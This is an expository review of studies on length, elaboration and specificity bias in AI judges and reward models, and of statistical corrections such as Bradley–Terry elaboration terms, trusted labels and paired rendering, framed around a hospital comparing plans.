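Length also affects choices between descriptions. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed models a photograph, such as one of a bird, and asked them to choose the correct description out of four. GPT-4o wrote long and short versions of the options. The short ones were about half as long and mentioned two or three visible features. The table shows how often three models chose correctly when the options did not name the species or breed.

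| Model and subject | All four options short | Only the correct one short | All four options long | Only the correct one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, birds | 62.8% | 45.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini, birds | 66.0% | 44.3% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, birds | 54.5% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, dogs | 75.6% | 55.8% | 86.1% | 97.8% |
| o4-mini, dogs | 73.6% | 46.9% | 86.1% | 96.7% |
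| Claude Sonnet 4.5, dogs | 69.2% | 57.5% | 68.1% | 86.9% |

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence of a bias, because a long correct description gives the model more features to recognize, which would help a careful judge too. The first two columns are better evidence, because the correct option is short in both and only the wrong options gain detail. Each added feature might not match the photograph, so a careful judge should find the long wrong options easier to reject. Yet GPT-4o lost 18 points on birds and 20 on dogs, and o4-mini lost 22 and 27. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nothing on birds but 12 points on dogs.

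These losses may not be due to length itself, since the longer options also contained more visual detail. Similar birds share many features, so a long description of the wrong species may contain several that fit the photograph. A model might add up the features that fit, much as people add up support in support theory, and give less weight to those that don't. It would then choose the long wrong description over a short correct one.

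The effect was weaker when the model had better evidence. When the options named the species, GPT-4o's loss on birds shrank from 18 to 6 points. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs, the preference for longer options grew. They also studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that processes its input in successive layers, and estimated which option it leaned toward after each layer. On 200 bird questions, it didn't lean toward the long wrong option in the early layers, but on average it did from the 14th layer on.

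### How much depends on the judge?

Judges clearly differ in how much they prefer longer answers, but a judge's preference in one test doesn't reliably predict its preference in another. Mikhailov and colleagues also tested three of the judges in Soumik's study. Soumik's test was in English, so the table includes only the English pairs from the other study.

| Judge | How much more often than people it favored longer English answers | Score on expanded answers, minimal prompt |
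|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.8 points | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.4 points | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 points | +0.40 |

Llama favored longer answers in both studies. Claude favored them much more than people did when the answers naturally differed in length, but it had no clear preference when the extra length added no facts. Perhaps it gives more weight than people do to the additional content of longer answers, or to their formatting, which it favored in Soumik's test. Gemini's preference was closer to people's when lengths differed naturally, but it clearly preferred answers that had been expanded without new facts. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

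The results for older and newer judges are also mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded redundant padding, while the five language-model judges from 2026 penalized it. But the medical judges, also 2026 models, ranked longer answers much higher. These findings are consistent if newer judges penalize plainly redundant wording but still reward length that seems to add something.

An evaluator can't assume that an AI judge favors longer answers, or that a newer one doesn't. The hospital would have to test its own judge with its own prompt, on plan descriptions like the ones it wants to compare. Even a judge that doesn't favor longer answers may favor elaborate writing. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues of Jev, a typed decision model. Jev doesn't prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

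## Is it length that sways the judge, or apparent substance?

Jev's results suggest that a judge can favor writing that seems substantial even when length doesn't affect its choice. To find out what judges favor, researchers have compared informative answers with merely long ones, and have added specific-sounding material while changing the length as little as possible.

### Information and length

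Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and a civil tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. For an answer $z$ to a request $x$, they assume that

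$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x),$$

where $Q$ is perceived quality, $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. They measured information mass as conditional entropy, a statistic that doesn't rise when a text merely repeats itself.

The test used 805 requests from AlpacaEval, a common test set for chatbots. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each request, wrote several altered versions, and then judged each version against the ordinary answer. The ordinary answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Both results are evidence against a simple preference for length.

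More informative answers did win. The table shows how often GPT-4 and human judges preferred each version to the ordinary answer.

| Version of the answer | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Detailed, with an instruction to be relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% |

People valued detail about as much as GPT-4 did. Going from the concise to the detailed version raised the win rate by 50 points with GPT-4 and 51 with people. The detailed answers presumably told readers more, so bias isn't needed to explain most of GPT-4's preference. The two could still disagree on individual requests, such as one to decide whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words and people preferred a much shorter one.

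Reward models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues tested ten, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

However, information mass doesn't distinguish useful information from useless, or true from false. The experiment shows that a judge's choices depend on more than length, but the judge may still favor text that only looks informative.

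### Elaboration that adds nothing

Xu and colleagues tested this with answers whose quality they knew in advance. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements, drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. An answer's quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the answers listed the statements tersely. The rest followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no facts. The researchers distributed these clauses so that the elaborated answers were, on average, no better or worse than the terse ones.

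In direct tests with equal content, GPT-4o-mini always favored versions with such clauses but marked down versions with obvious filler. A judge that responded only to length would have chosen the longer version in both cases, so GPT-4o-mini must have responded to the apparent substance of the added words.

Fifteen judges then compared all the pairs in sets of 30 answers, in both orders, which takes 870 verdicts per set. The prompt asked which answer was "more accurate and complete". Xu and colleagues described the verdicts with the model

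$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)} = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa,$$

where answer $a$ comes first, $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and $\kappa$ is the judge's preference for the first position. The coefficient $c$ measures the preference for elaboration. Comparisons alone can't separate $c$ from quality, but here the researchers could assume that the two were unrelated because they had built the answers that way.

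Exactly five answers in each set contained no false statements. The third column shows the share of these answers that placed in the top five when the researchers ranked all the answers by the judge's verdicts, without correcting for elaboration.

| Judge | Preference for elaboration ($c$) | Best answers found | Sets judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.45 | 64% | 10 |
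| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +1.00 | 80% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.63 | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | 100% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.38 | 100% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 86% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.22 | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 1 |
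| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, elaboration multiplied the odds of winning by $e^{1.78} \approx 5.9$. Elaborated answers with false statements displaced terse, entirely true answers from its top five. It favored elaboration about as much in a second test with statements about programming (coefficient 1.74). The other four judges at the top of the table are also cheap models, which evaluators tend to use for large numbers of comparisons. The weakest judge, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, found fewer of the best answers than random guessing would, so its bias against elaboration is weak evidence about competent judges.

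The coefficients are better for ranking the judges than for measuring the size of the effect. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient of 0.98 predicts that it will choose the elaborated version of otherwise equal answers about 70 percent of the time, averaged over both orders. In the direct test, it chose that version every time. The fitting method pulls coefficients toward zero, which may explain part of the gap.

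A perfect score in the third column doesn't rule out a preference for elaboration either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found all the best answers, but its coefficient of 0.63 would nearly double the odds that it picks an elaborated answer over an equally good terse one. A judge can recognize a clear difference in quality and still favor the more elaborate answer when the two are close. If the hospital's two plans are about equally good, this preference could decide which one wins.

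The evidence is thinnest for the strongest judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged only one set, so their low coefficients mean only that a small test found no clear preference. Xu and colleagues dropped GPT-5.5 because they received only about 30 percent of its verdicts. Their study also doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lukassen and colleagues found that those two mark down redundant padding, but GPT-4o-mini does too, so this finding doesn't show how the newer models respond to elaboration.

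### Figures, technical terms and explanations

Added detail can also include specific claims, which may be false. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, collected cases where judges had preferred a wrong answer, guessed what had attracted the judges, and tested each guess on further examples. One of the six biases they identified was concreteness bias, in which a judge credits specific details, such as figures, technical terms and citations of authorities, whether or not they are correct.

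They wrote 14 pairs to test for a preference for specificity, each with a right answer and a more specific wrong one. They kept the longer answer to at most twice the length of the shorter one, because a judge they had trained began to respond to length when the wrong answer exceeded that limit. They used another 17 pairs to test for a preference for length. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the right answer, with each pair shown in both orders.

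| Judge | When the wrong answer was more specific | When the wrong answer was longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 62% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 21% |
| Llama-2-70B | 50% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43% | 35% |

Specific details misled these judges less often than length did, although the two tests used different questions, which may not have been equally hard. With only 28 verdicts per judge on specific details, small differences mean little. We also can't tell how many of the mistakes the details caused, because there are no scores for the same wrong answers without the details.

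Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, made this before-and-after comparison. A large language model rewrote wrong answers to give them a feature that might appeal to a judge, while keeping the final conclusion. If the judge then chose more wrong answers than before, the feature counted as a bias. The answers came from JudgeBench, a collection of 620 pairs where one answer is objectively correct. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the error rates were:

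| Wrong answers rewritten to be | Errors |
|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 36.7% |
| Longer | 43.5% |
| More explanatory | 45.1% |
| Apparently more precise | 46.4% |
| More elaborate | 46.8% |

Lai and colleagues call the preference for apparent precision "accuracy bias", but it includes a preference for precise claims that are wrong. Precision, explanation and elaboration did slightly more harm than length, though with 620 pairs these small gaps could be due to chance. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the length about the same unless the feature concerned length, and it rarely corrected an answer by accident. In a check of three sets of rewritten answers, both answers reached the same conclusion in 8.5 percent of pairs, compared with 6.6 percent of the original pairs.

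The rewritten answers still grew, so Lai and colleagues cut them back to roughly their original length and tested two judges on another collection of pairs. Rewriting had raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, and cutting lowered it to 27.9 percent. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 percent, then fell to 36.1 percent. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause, because the rates stayed above their starting points. But they stayed only 1 to 3 points above, after rises of at least 20 points. The test doesn't show whether length caused most of the rise or the cuts removed the material that made the answers persuasive.

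A second test kept the difference in length small from the start. In the 1,178 pairs Lai and colleagues assembled, the rewritten wrong answers averaged only 8.4 percent longer than the originals. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7 percent of these pairs, compared with 36.7 percent of the original JudgeBench pairs. For Doubao-Seed-1.6, errors rose from 11.9 to 20.4 percent. Such a small difference in length is unlikely to explain such large increases. However, the researchers kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly whichever answer came first. This selected for pairs that were already hard, so the increases overstate the effect of rewriting.

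### Why single scores look different

When judges score one answer at a time, elaboration seems to matter much less. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had GPT-4o rewrite good answers to 50 questions in 11 ways each. Six judges then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 and the wordier versions 8.78. Richer wording, with extra context and examples, also had little effect. Factual errors lowered GPT-4o's average to 4.00, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalized them even more.

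This doesn't contradict the results for cheap judges in pairwise comparisons. Gao and colleagues chose the 50 questions whose original answers scored highest, so richer wording had little room to raise the scores. The scoring instructions also stressed correctness and relevance. Finally, scores are coarser than direct comparisons, so they can hide a weak preference.

It is unclear from one result whether impressive references lower an answer's score. GPT-4o gave answers that cited an irrelevant or incorrect authority an average of only 3.94, but it was supposed to have given every rewritten answer at least 9 before the test, apparently under a different prompt. If the prompts did differ, the low average may depend heavily on how the prompt was worded.

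Two judges can also disagree about the same style. Gao and colleagues trained a small model on either 50 original answers or 50 rewritten ones, and had two judges score its answers to new questions. GPT-4o scored the model trained on original answers higher on average, 8.86 to 8.46. JudgeLM, an open model trained specifically for evaluation, scored the one trained on rewritten answers slightly higher, 8.57 to 8.51.

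### Citations that the judge can't check

Relevant references have a different effect from irrelevant ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, where researchers had already picked the better answer in each pair. Four open judges compared the same pairs. The analysis estimated the effect of each feature of an answer, including its length and how much of its content the other answer lacked, while holding the other features constant.

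They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites one source four times scores 0, and one that cites four sources once each scores 2. When an answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges.

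The judges gave citations about three to four times as much weight as people did, even though only the people could open the cited sources. The prompt did ask the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations", so it wasn't wrong of them to look at citations. The answers weren't rewritten versions of each other, so some other difference between them may also have contributed.

Having more citations in total didn't help an answer win. When an answer's lead in total citations over the other answer grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 points with people, 12.8 points with Skywork and 2.1 points with Llama, with no clear effect for the other two AI judges. Skywork was the only one of the four trained specifically to evaluate answers. If a judge had given credit for every citation, a larger lead would have raised the answer's chance of winning.

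Content also mattered more to the judges than to people. With length and citations held constant, each standard deviation of additional content that the rival answer lacked raised an answer's win rate by 4.2 points with people and by much more with all four judges. We would expect this if judges respond mainly to information, or to what looks like information. But the other two judges, Gemma and Qwen, still strongly favored longer answers when content was held constant. Telling the judges not to favor length changed at most 3 percent of each judge's verdicts.

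### Job candidates, products and plans

The hospital has to compare plans, and there is much less evidence about options of this kind. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes one product, job candidate or plan at two levels of detail while keeping its rival's description the same. The closest studies are about hiring.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each resume in five forms with the same qualifications: the original, one with redundant summaries, one in continuous prose, one with AI-polished wording, and one with errors like those from a faulty file conversion. Six small open models scored every resume separately, and the candidate with the higher score won. Changing the form altered 28.5 to 45.6 percent of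 the decisions, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, redundant summaries alone altered 25.2 percent, and conversion errors altered 47.2 percent.

These large effects show that small models' decisions are unstable when the wording changes, though a change from a tie to a narrow lead also counted as an altered decision. They don't show a preference for detail, because both resumes in a pair changed form together and neither candidate gained an advantage in length. In a small test, this instability could hide an effect of detail or be mistaken for one.

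*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares candidates whose resumes differed slightly in length because some languages, activities and hobbies have longer names than others. Across models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average correlation between length and win rate was −0.02. When the models scored resumes one at a time, the correlation was −0.11, so longer resumes did marginally worse. The extra characters carried almost no information about the candidates' ability to do the job, so a fuller account of relevant experience might have a very different effect.

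The effect of length is hard to test fairly, because shortening an application may remove real accomplishments, and an employer who prefers the candidate with more accomplishments isn't necessarily biased. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that changes one feature of an application at a time and checks whether a model's decision changes. A language model screens out features that the system can't vary without changing something else.

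Studies of product choice usually avoid the problem by removing differences in detail. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used descriptions of competing products that covered the same attributes and were within five words of each other in length. This is sensible in a study of price and quality, but it doesn't show what would happen if one seller wrote more than the other.

### Which of these effects resemble unpacking?

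The findings are easier to reconcile when we sort them by what the additional words contribute.

| Added material | Response of the judges | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller coverage of the question | Preferred, by people as well | New relevant information |
| Authoritative clauses without facts | Strongly preferred by several cheap judges, with little effect on the strongest | Content-free elaboration |
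| Repetition, filler or unrelated material | Usually marked down | Padding |
| Exact figures and technical terms in a wrong answer | Misled many older or smaller judges | Mostly narrowing detail |
| Explanations in a wrong answer | Misled a small judge more often | Rationale |

An exact figure narrows a claim, so "reminders raise attendance by 23 percent" can't be more probable than "reminders raise attendance". A judge that finds the precise version more credible is making a conjunction error. But a correct figure can make an answer more useful, so preferring precision is a mistake only when the judge treats precision as a sign of truth.

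Some of the detailed answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment probably did unpack general claims. A request for comprehensive coverage might turn "exercise is good for your health" into a list of the benefits. But the same request also brings in new facts and explanations, and the win rate doesn't show how much of the judge's preference came from the unpacking and how much from the new material.

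Like unpacking, content-free elaboration lengthens an option's description without changing the option. But it names no components, so it can't remind a judge of anything the judge had overlooked. The memory mechanism in support theory therefore can't explain why GPT-4o-mini preferred it. The judge may instead treat a confident, expansive style as a sign of knowledge, which is often reasonable when good writers are also well informed.

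Tests of unpacking should therefore control for apparent substance as well as length. Suppose a judge prefers "reminders by post, telephone, text message or some other means" to plain "reminders". A control with neutral extra words isn't enough, because judges may mark those words down as filler. The test also needs a version of equal length that sounds substantive but names no components, such as "reminders through a carefully coordinated process of patient communication". If the judge favors that version as much as the list, apparent substance would be enough to explain the preference. If it favors the list more, naming the components probably also contributed.

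## How can bias toward detail be told apart from recognition of quality?

Researchers who write the descriptions themselves know what each version adds, but the hospital has only the plans its staff submitted and the judge's verdicts on them. If the judge keeps choosing plans with fuller descriptions, it may be biased toward detail, or those plans may be better.

### Is detail fair evidence?

One good reason to trust a detailed plan more is that people can check the details. If a plan says the hospital will text patients two days before their appointments, a reader can ask whether the hospital has their mobile numbers, while "the hospital will send patients reminders" leaves little to check. Detail may also show that somebody has done the work. A planner who has decided who sends the messages and who fills canceled slots has probably already solved some problems.

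In some fields, good work may take more words. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Their instructions varied six properties, such as precision and completeness, but not length. The better answers were still longer on average in all 30 tasks, and the best were typically about twice as long as the weakest. The researchers suggest this may be inherent in legal work, where quality often means covering unusual cases and competing interpretations.

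But detail is evidence of work only if it takes work to produce, and a language model can write a detailed plan in seconds. Checkable details matter only if somebody checks them, and a judge that sees only the text can't look up the mobile numbers. Such a judge can seem accurate just because detail usually goes along with truth. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. In the original collection, the more informative answer was misleading in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was misleading in 50 percent of those left, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

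Even an experiment that changes the length of an answer may not separate bias toward detail from recognition of quality. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better in 66.9 percent of comparisons. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers then kept the best answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, making it longer than the best answer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged the new pairs, and the best answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

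If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, we can split these figures into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7.$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage. With so few lawyers, the true share could be anywhere from about 44 to 94 percent. More importantly, $L$ may not reflect bias, because the new answers may also have contained more useful analysis, which would justify the lawyers' preference.

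### A term for elaboration

Many evaluators try to remove the effect of detail with statistics. They usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise verdicts into a score for each option. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the strength of option $i$. This has the same form as the formula in support theory, with strength in place of support. If we write each strength as $\gamma_i = e^{\theta_i}$, only the difference in quality, $\theta_i - \theta_j$, matters. An option wins 50 percent of the time against an equal, 73 percent when it leads by 1 and 88 percent when it leads by 2.

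Evaluators can allow for bias by adding a term for elaboration, as Xu and colleagues did for their fifteen judges. They replace each option's real quality, $\theta$, with an apparent quality, $\theta + cx$. As before, $x$ is 1 for an elaborated option and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the judge's preference for elaboration.

The judge's verdicts depend only on apparent quality. Suppose the hospital has three plans, and only the one for joint clinics is described in detail. The table gives two explanations of the judge's verdicts.

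| Plan | Real quality if the judge is biased ($c = 1$) | Real quality if the judge is unbiased ($c = 0$) | Apparent quality in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders (terse) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint clinics (elaborated) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Longer opening hours (terse) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both explanations, reminders and joint clinics each win half of their comparisons with each other and 88 percent of their comparisons with longer opening hours. So the hospital cannot learn from any verdict on these descriptions whether reminders are better than joint clinics or only equally good.

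The same trick works for any number of options. We can add any amount $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborated option and subtract it from $c$, because

$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)\,x = \theta + cx.$$

Xu and colleagues conclude that pairwise verdicts alone can't separate quality from bias when each option has its own quality and one fixed description. They note that statisticians already knew the mathematics, but that people who correct AI judges had overlooked it. A preference for the option shown first doesn't cause this problem, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

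Statistical software still returns a value for $c$, because the usual method also assumes in advance that large values of quality and bias are unlikely. This assumption is called a prior. With enough verdicts to determine every option's apparent quality $\varphi$, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of options, and $\lambda$ and $1/\tau^2$ are the strengths of the assumptions about quality and bias. The method therefore attributes to bias whatever part of apparent quality goes along with elaboration. In effect, it assumes that real quality and elaboration are unrelated.

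The formula gives strange results for the hospital's plans. With only the reminders and the joint clinics, apparent quality is 2 for both, so the covariance and the estimated bias are zero. If we add the longer opening hours and use the settings of Xu and colleagues ($\lambda = 1$, $1/\tau^2 = 0.1$), the estimate rises to 0.87, and the joint clinics drop well below the reminders. The judge and those two plans are the same as before, but adding a poor plan with a terse description makes elaboration correlate with apparent quality.

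Chatbot rankings are a somewhat different case. Each chatbot writes many answers of different lengths, so a statistical model can compare its longer answers with its shorter ones and give a definite estimate of the effect of length. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added formatting and the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ranking. They divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500.

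But the estimate can count quality as bias. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be longer and better for that reason. The method also needs long and short answers from every chatbot. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a chatbot always writes more than its opponent, nobody can accurately estimate how it would do at equal length.

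Even so, these corrections can be useful. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an AI judge's win rates for length, and the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This brought the judge closer to people's votes, but not necessarily to quality, because length was also the strongest style factor in those votes. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) still recommends a Bradley–Terry model with a term for verbosity.

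### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

Xu and colleagues tried corrections for length on three public collections. One was LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction, and experts agreed on which one 94 percent of the time. For the 134 pairs in the "Neighbor" subset, Zeng, Yu and colleagues paired a weaker model's answer to the instruction with a stronger answer to a similar but different instruction, so the wrong answer is often more polished. They kept mostly pairs that had misled ChatGPT and checked them by hand. They also wrote 46 misleading pairs themselves and took 100 ordinary pairs from existing collections.

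SummEval contains 16 computer-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. According to *WIDAR* (2022), three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary. Their instructions, given in *SummEval* (2020), were to score each summary's relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports that Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each. GPT-4 ranked the answers.

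The LLMBar figures in the table show how often the verdicts matched the human labels. The other figures show what share of the best options the ranking found.

| Collection | Standard of quality | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor pairs | Human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, handwritten pairs | Human labels | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Human labels | 94% | 93% |
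| SummEval (20 articles) | Human ratings | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | GPT-4's ranking | 58% | 52% |

The correction helped where the judge had favored longer answers too often. In the Neighbor pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40 percent of the time, but the longer answer was the right one only 13 percent of the time. In the ordinary pairs, it preferred the longer answer 55 percent of the time and the longer answer was right 56 percent of the time, so there was no bias toward length to correct.

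The gains on LLMBar don't contradict the result about pairwise verdicts, because this correction used human labels. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the label from the judge's preference and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. The 86 percent accuracy on the Neighbor pairs shows that length was misleading there, but not that the corrected judge could recognize the better answer. The right answer was longer in only 13 percent of those pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 87 percent of the time without any judge.

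On SummEval and Nectar, the correction used no labels, and it removed real signal because longer options tended to rank higher by the chosen standard. But that standard may favor length. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research that found people rated longer summaries higher. On Nectar, the standard is a ranking by GPT-4, so the loss shows only that the correction moved the results away from GPT-4's preferences.

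In simulations where Xu and colleagues knew the real quality, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually did harm. The harm began at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, with the lowest values when the judge was only slightly biased or there were few options. Correcting an unbiased judge lowered the share of the best options found from 86 to 79 percent. The hospital can't use these figures as a threshold, because it would have to know the real quality of its plans to calculate the correlation.

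### Trusted labels

One remedy is to collect a few verdicts from a source the evaluator has reason to trust, such as experts or a much stronger judge. Xu and colleagues rank the options with and without a bias correction, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

They tested this rule on 60 sets of options, drawing 100 different samples of labels for each set. With five labels, it wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. This doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. The 6,000 decisions aren't independent, because they come from only 60 sets, and if the rule failed on 6 percent of all such sets, there would still be a chance of about 2.5 percent of seeing no failure in 60:

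$$(1 - 0.06)^{60} \approx 0.025.$$

Xu and colleagues therefore put the error rate at no more than 6 percent.

The rule is much better at preventing harm from the correction than at securing its benefit. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it 22 percent of the time with five labels and 59 percent with 40. With 40 labels, the resulting rankings found 76 percent of the best answers on average, compared with 85 percent when the correction was always on.

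For a set of 30 options, 40 labels cover about 9 percent of the possible pairs. They cost about 14 cents when a strong AI judge supplied them, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts. Expert labels would cost far more. Reusing the AI labels across 100 similar sets would add only about a tenth to the cost of judging each set, but this assumes that detail is equally misleading in all of them. The strong judge must also be free of the cheap judge's bias toward detail, or its labels will support the biased ranking.

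Labels can also correct the scores of a judge that accepts or rejects one answer at a time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose these rates are 90 and 30 percent. If a chatbot is right half the time, the judge accepts

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

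of its answers. Knowing both rates, we can work back from 60 to the true 50 percent.

Reusing those labels for another chatbot can make matters worse, as Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Imagine a second chatbot that is right only 40 percent of the time but writes in such detail that the judge accepts half of its wrong answers. The judge accepts 66 percent of its answers in total. If we correct this figure with the rates from the first chatbot, we get

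$$\frac{0.66 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.60.$$

The second chatbot now seems 10 points better than the first, although it is 10 points worse. If some of the hospital's departments write much more detailed plans than others, the hospital needs labels for plans from both kinds of department.

### Paired rendering

Trusted labels bring in outside information about quality. Paired rendering instead changes what the judge compares. The evaluator prepares a short and a long version of every option with the same content, so that both versions share one quality $\theta$. When the judge compares the long version of a plan with the short version of the same plan, the quality terms cancel:

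$$(\theta + c) - \theta = c.$$

If the long version wins 73 percent of the time across both orders, $c$ is about 1. We can no longer explain this preference by assuming the long version is better.

To show that this depends on the design and not on the amount of data, Xu and colleagues wrote short and elaborated versions of up to 40 texts and collected verdicts from four open judges. They analyzed the same verdicts twice, once treating the two versions of each text as separate options and once giving them a shared quality. In each analysis, they tried a range of values for $c$, refitted everything else, and measured how much the fit changed, as given by the natural log of the verdicts' probability.

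| Texts, each in two versions | Comparisons per judge and set | Change in fit, separate qualities | Change in fit, shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

A change of zero means every value of $c$ fits the verdicts equally well. The change was zero in all 48 sets, even with 26 times as many comparisons. With a shared quality, even the smallest sets gave a change of 10.8, so the best value of $c$ made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value tested.

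Paired rendering works only if the two texts in each pair differ in detail and nothing else. Xu and colleagues could keep the content equal because they built each text from a fixed list of statements and added empty clauses. Real descriptions have to be rewritten, and a language model that rewrites a text may change more than its length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o also corrected typing errors when they asked it to change something else. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then also measure the effect of those corrections.

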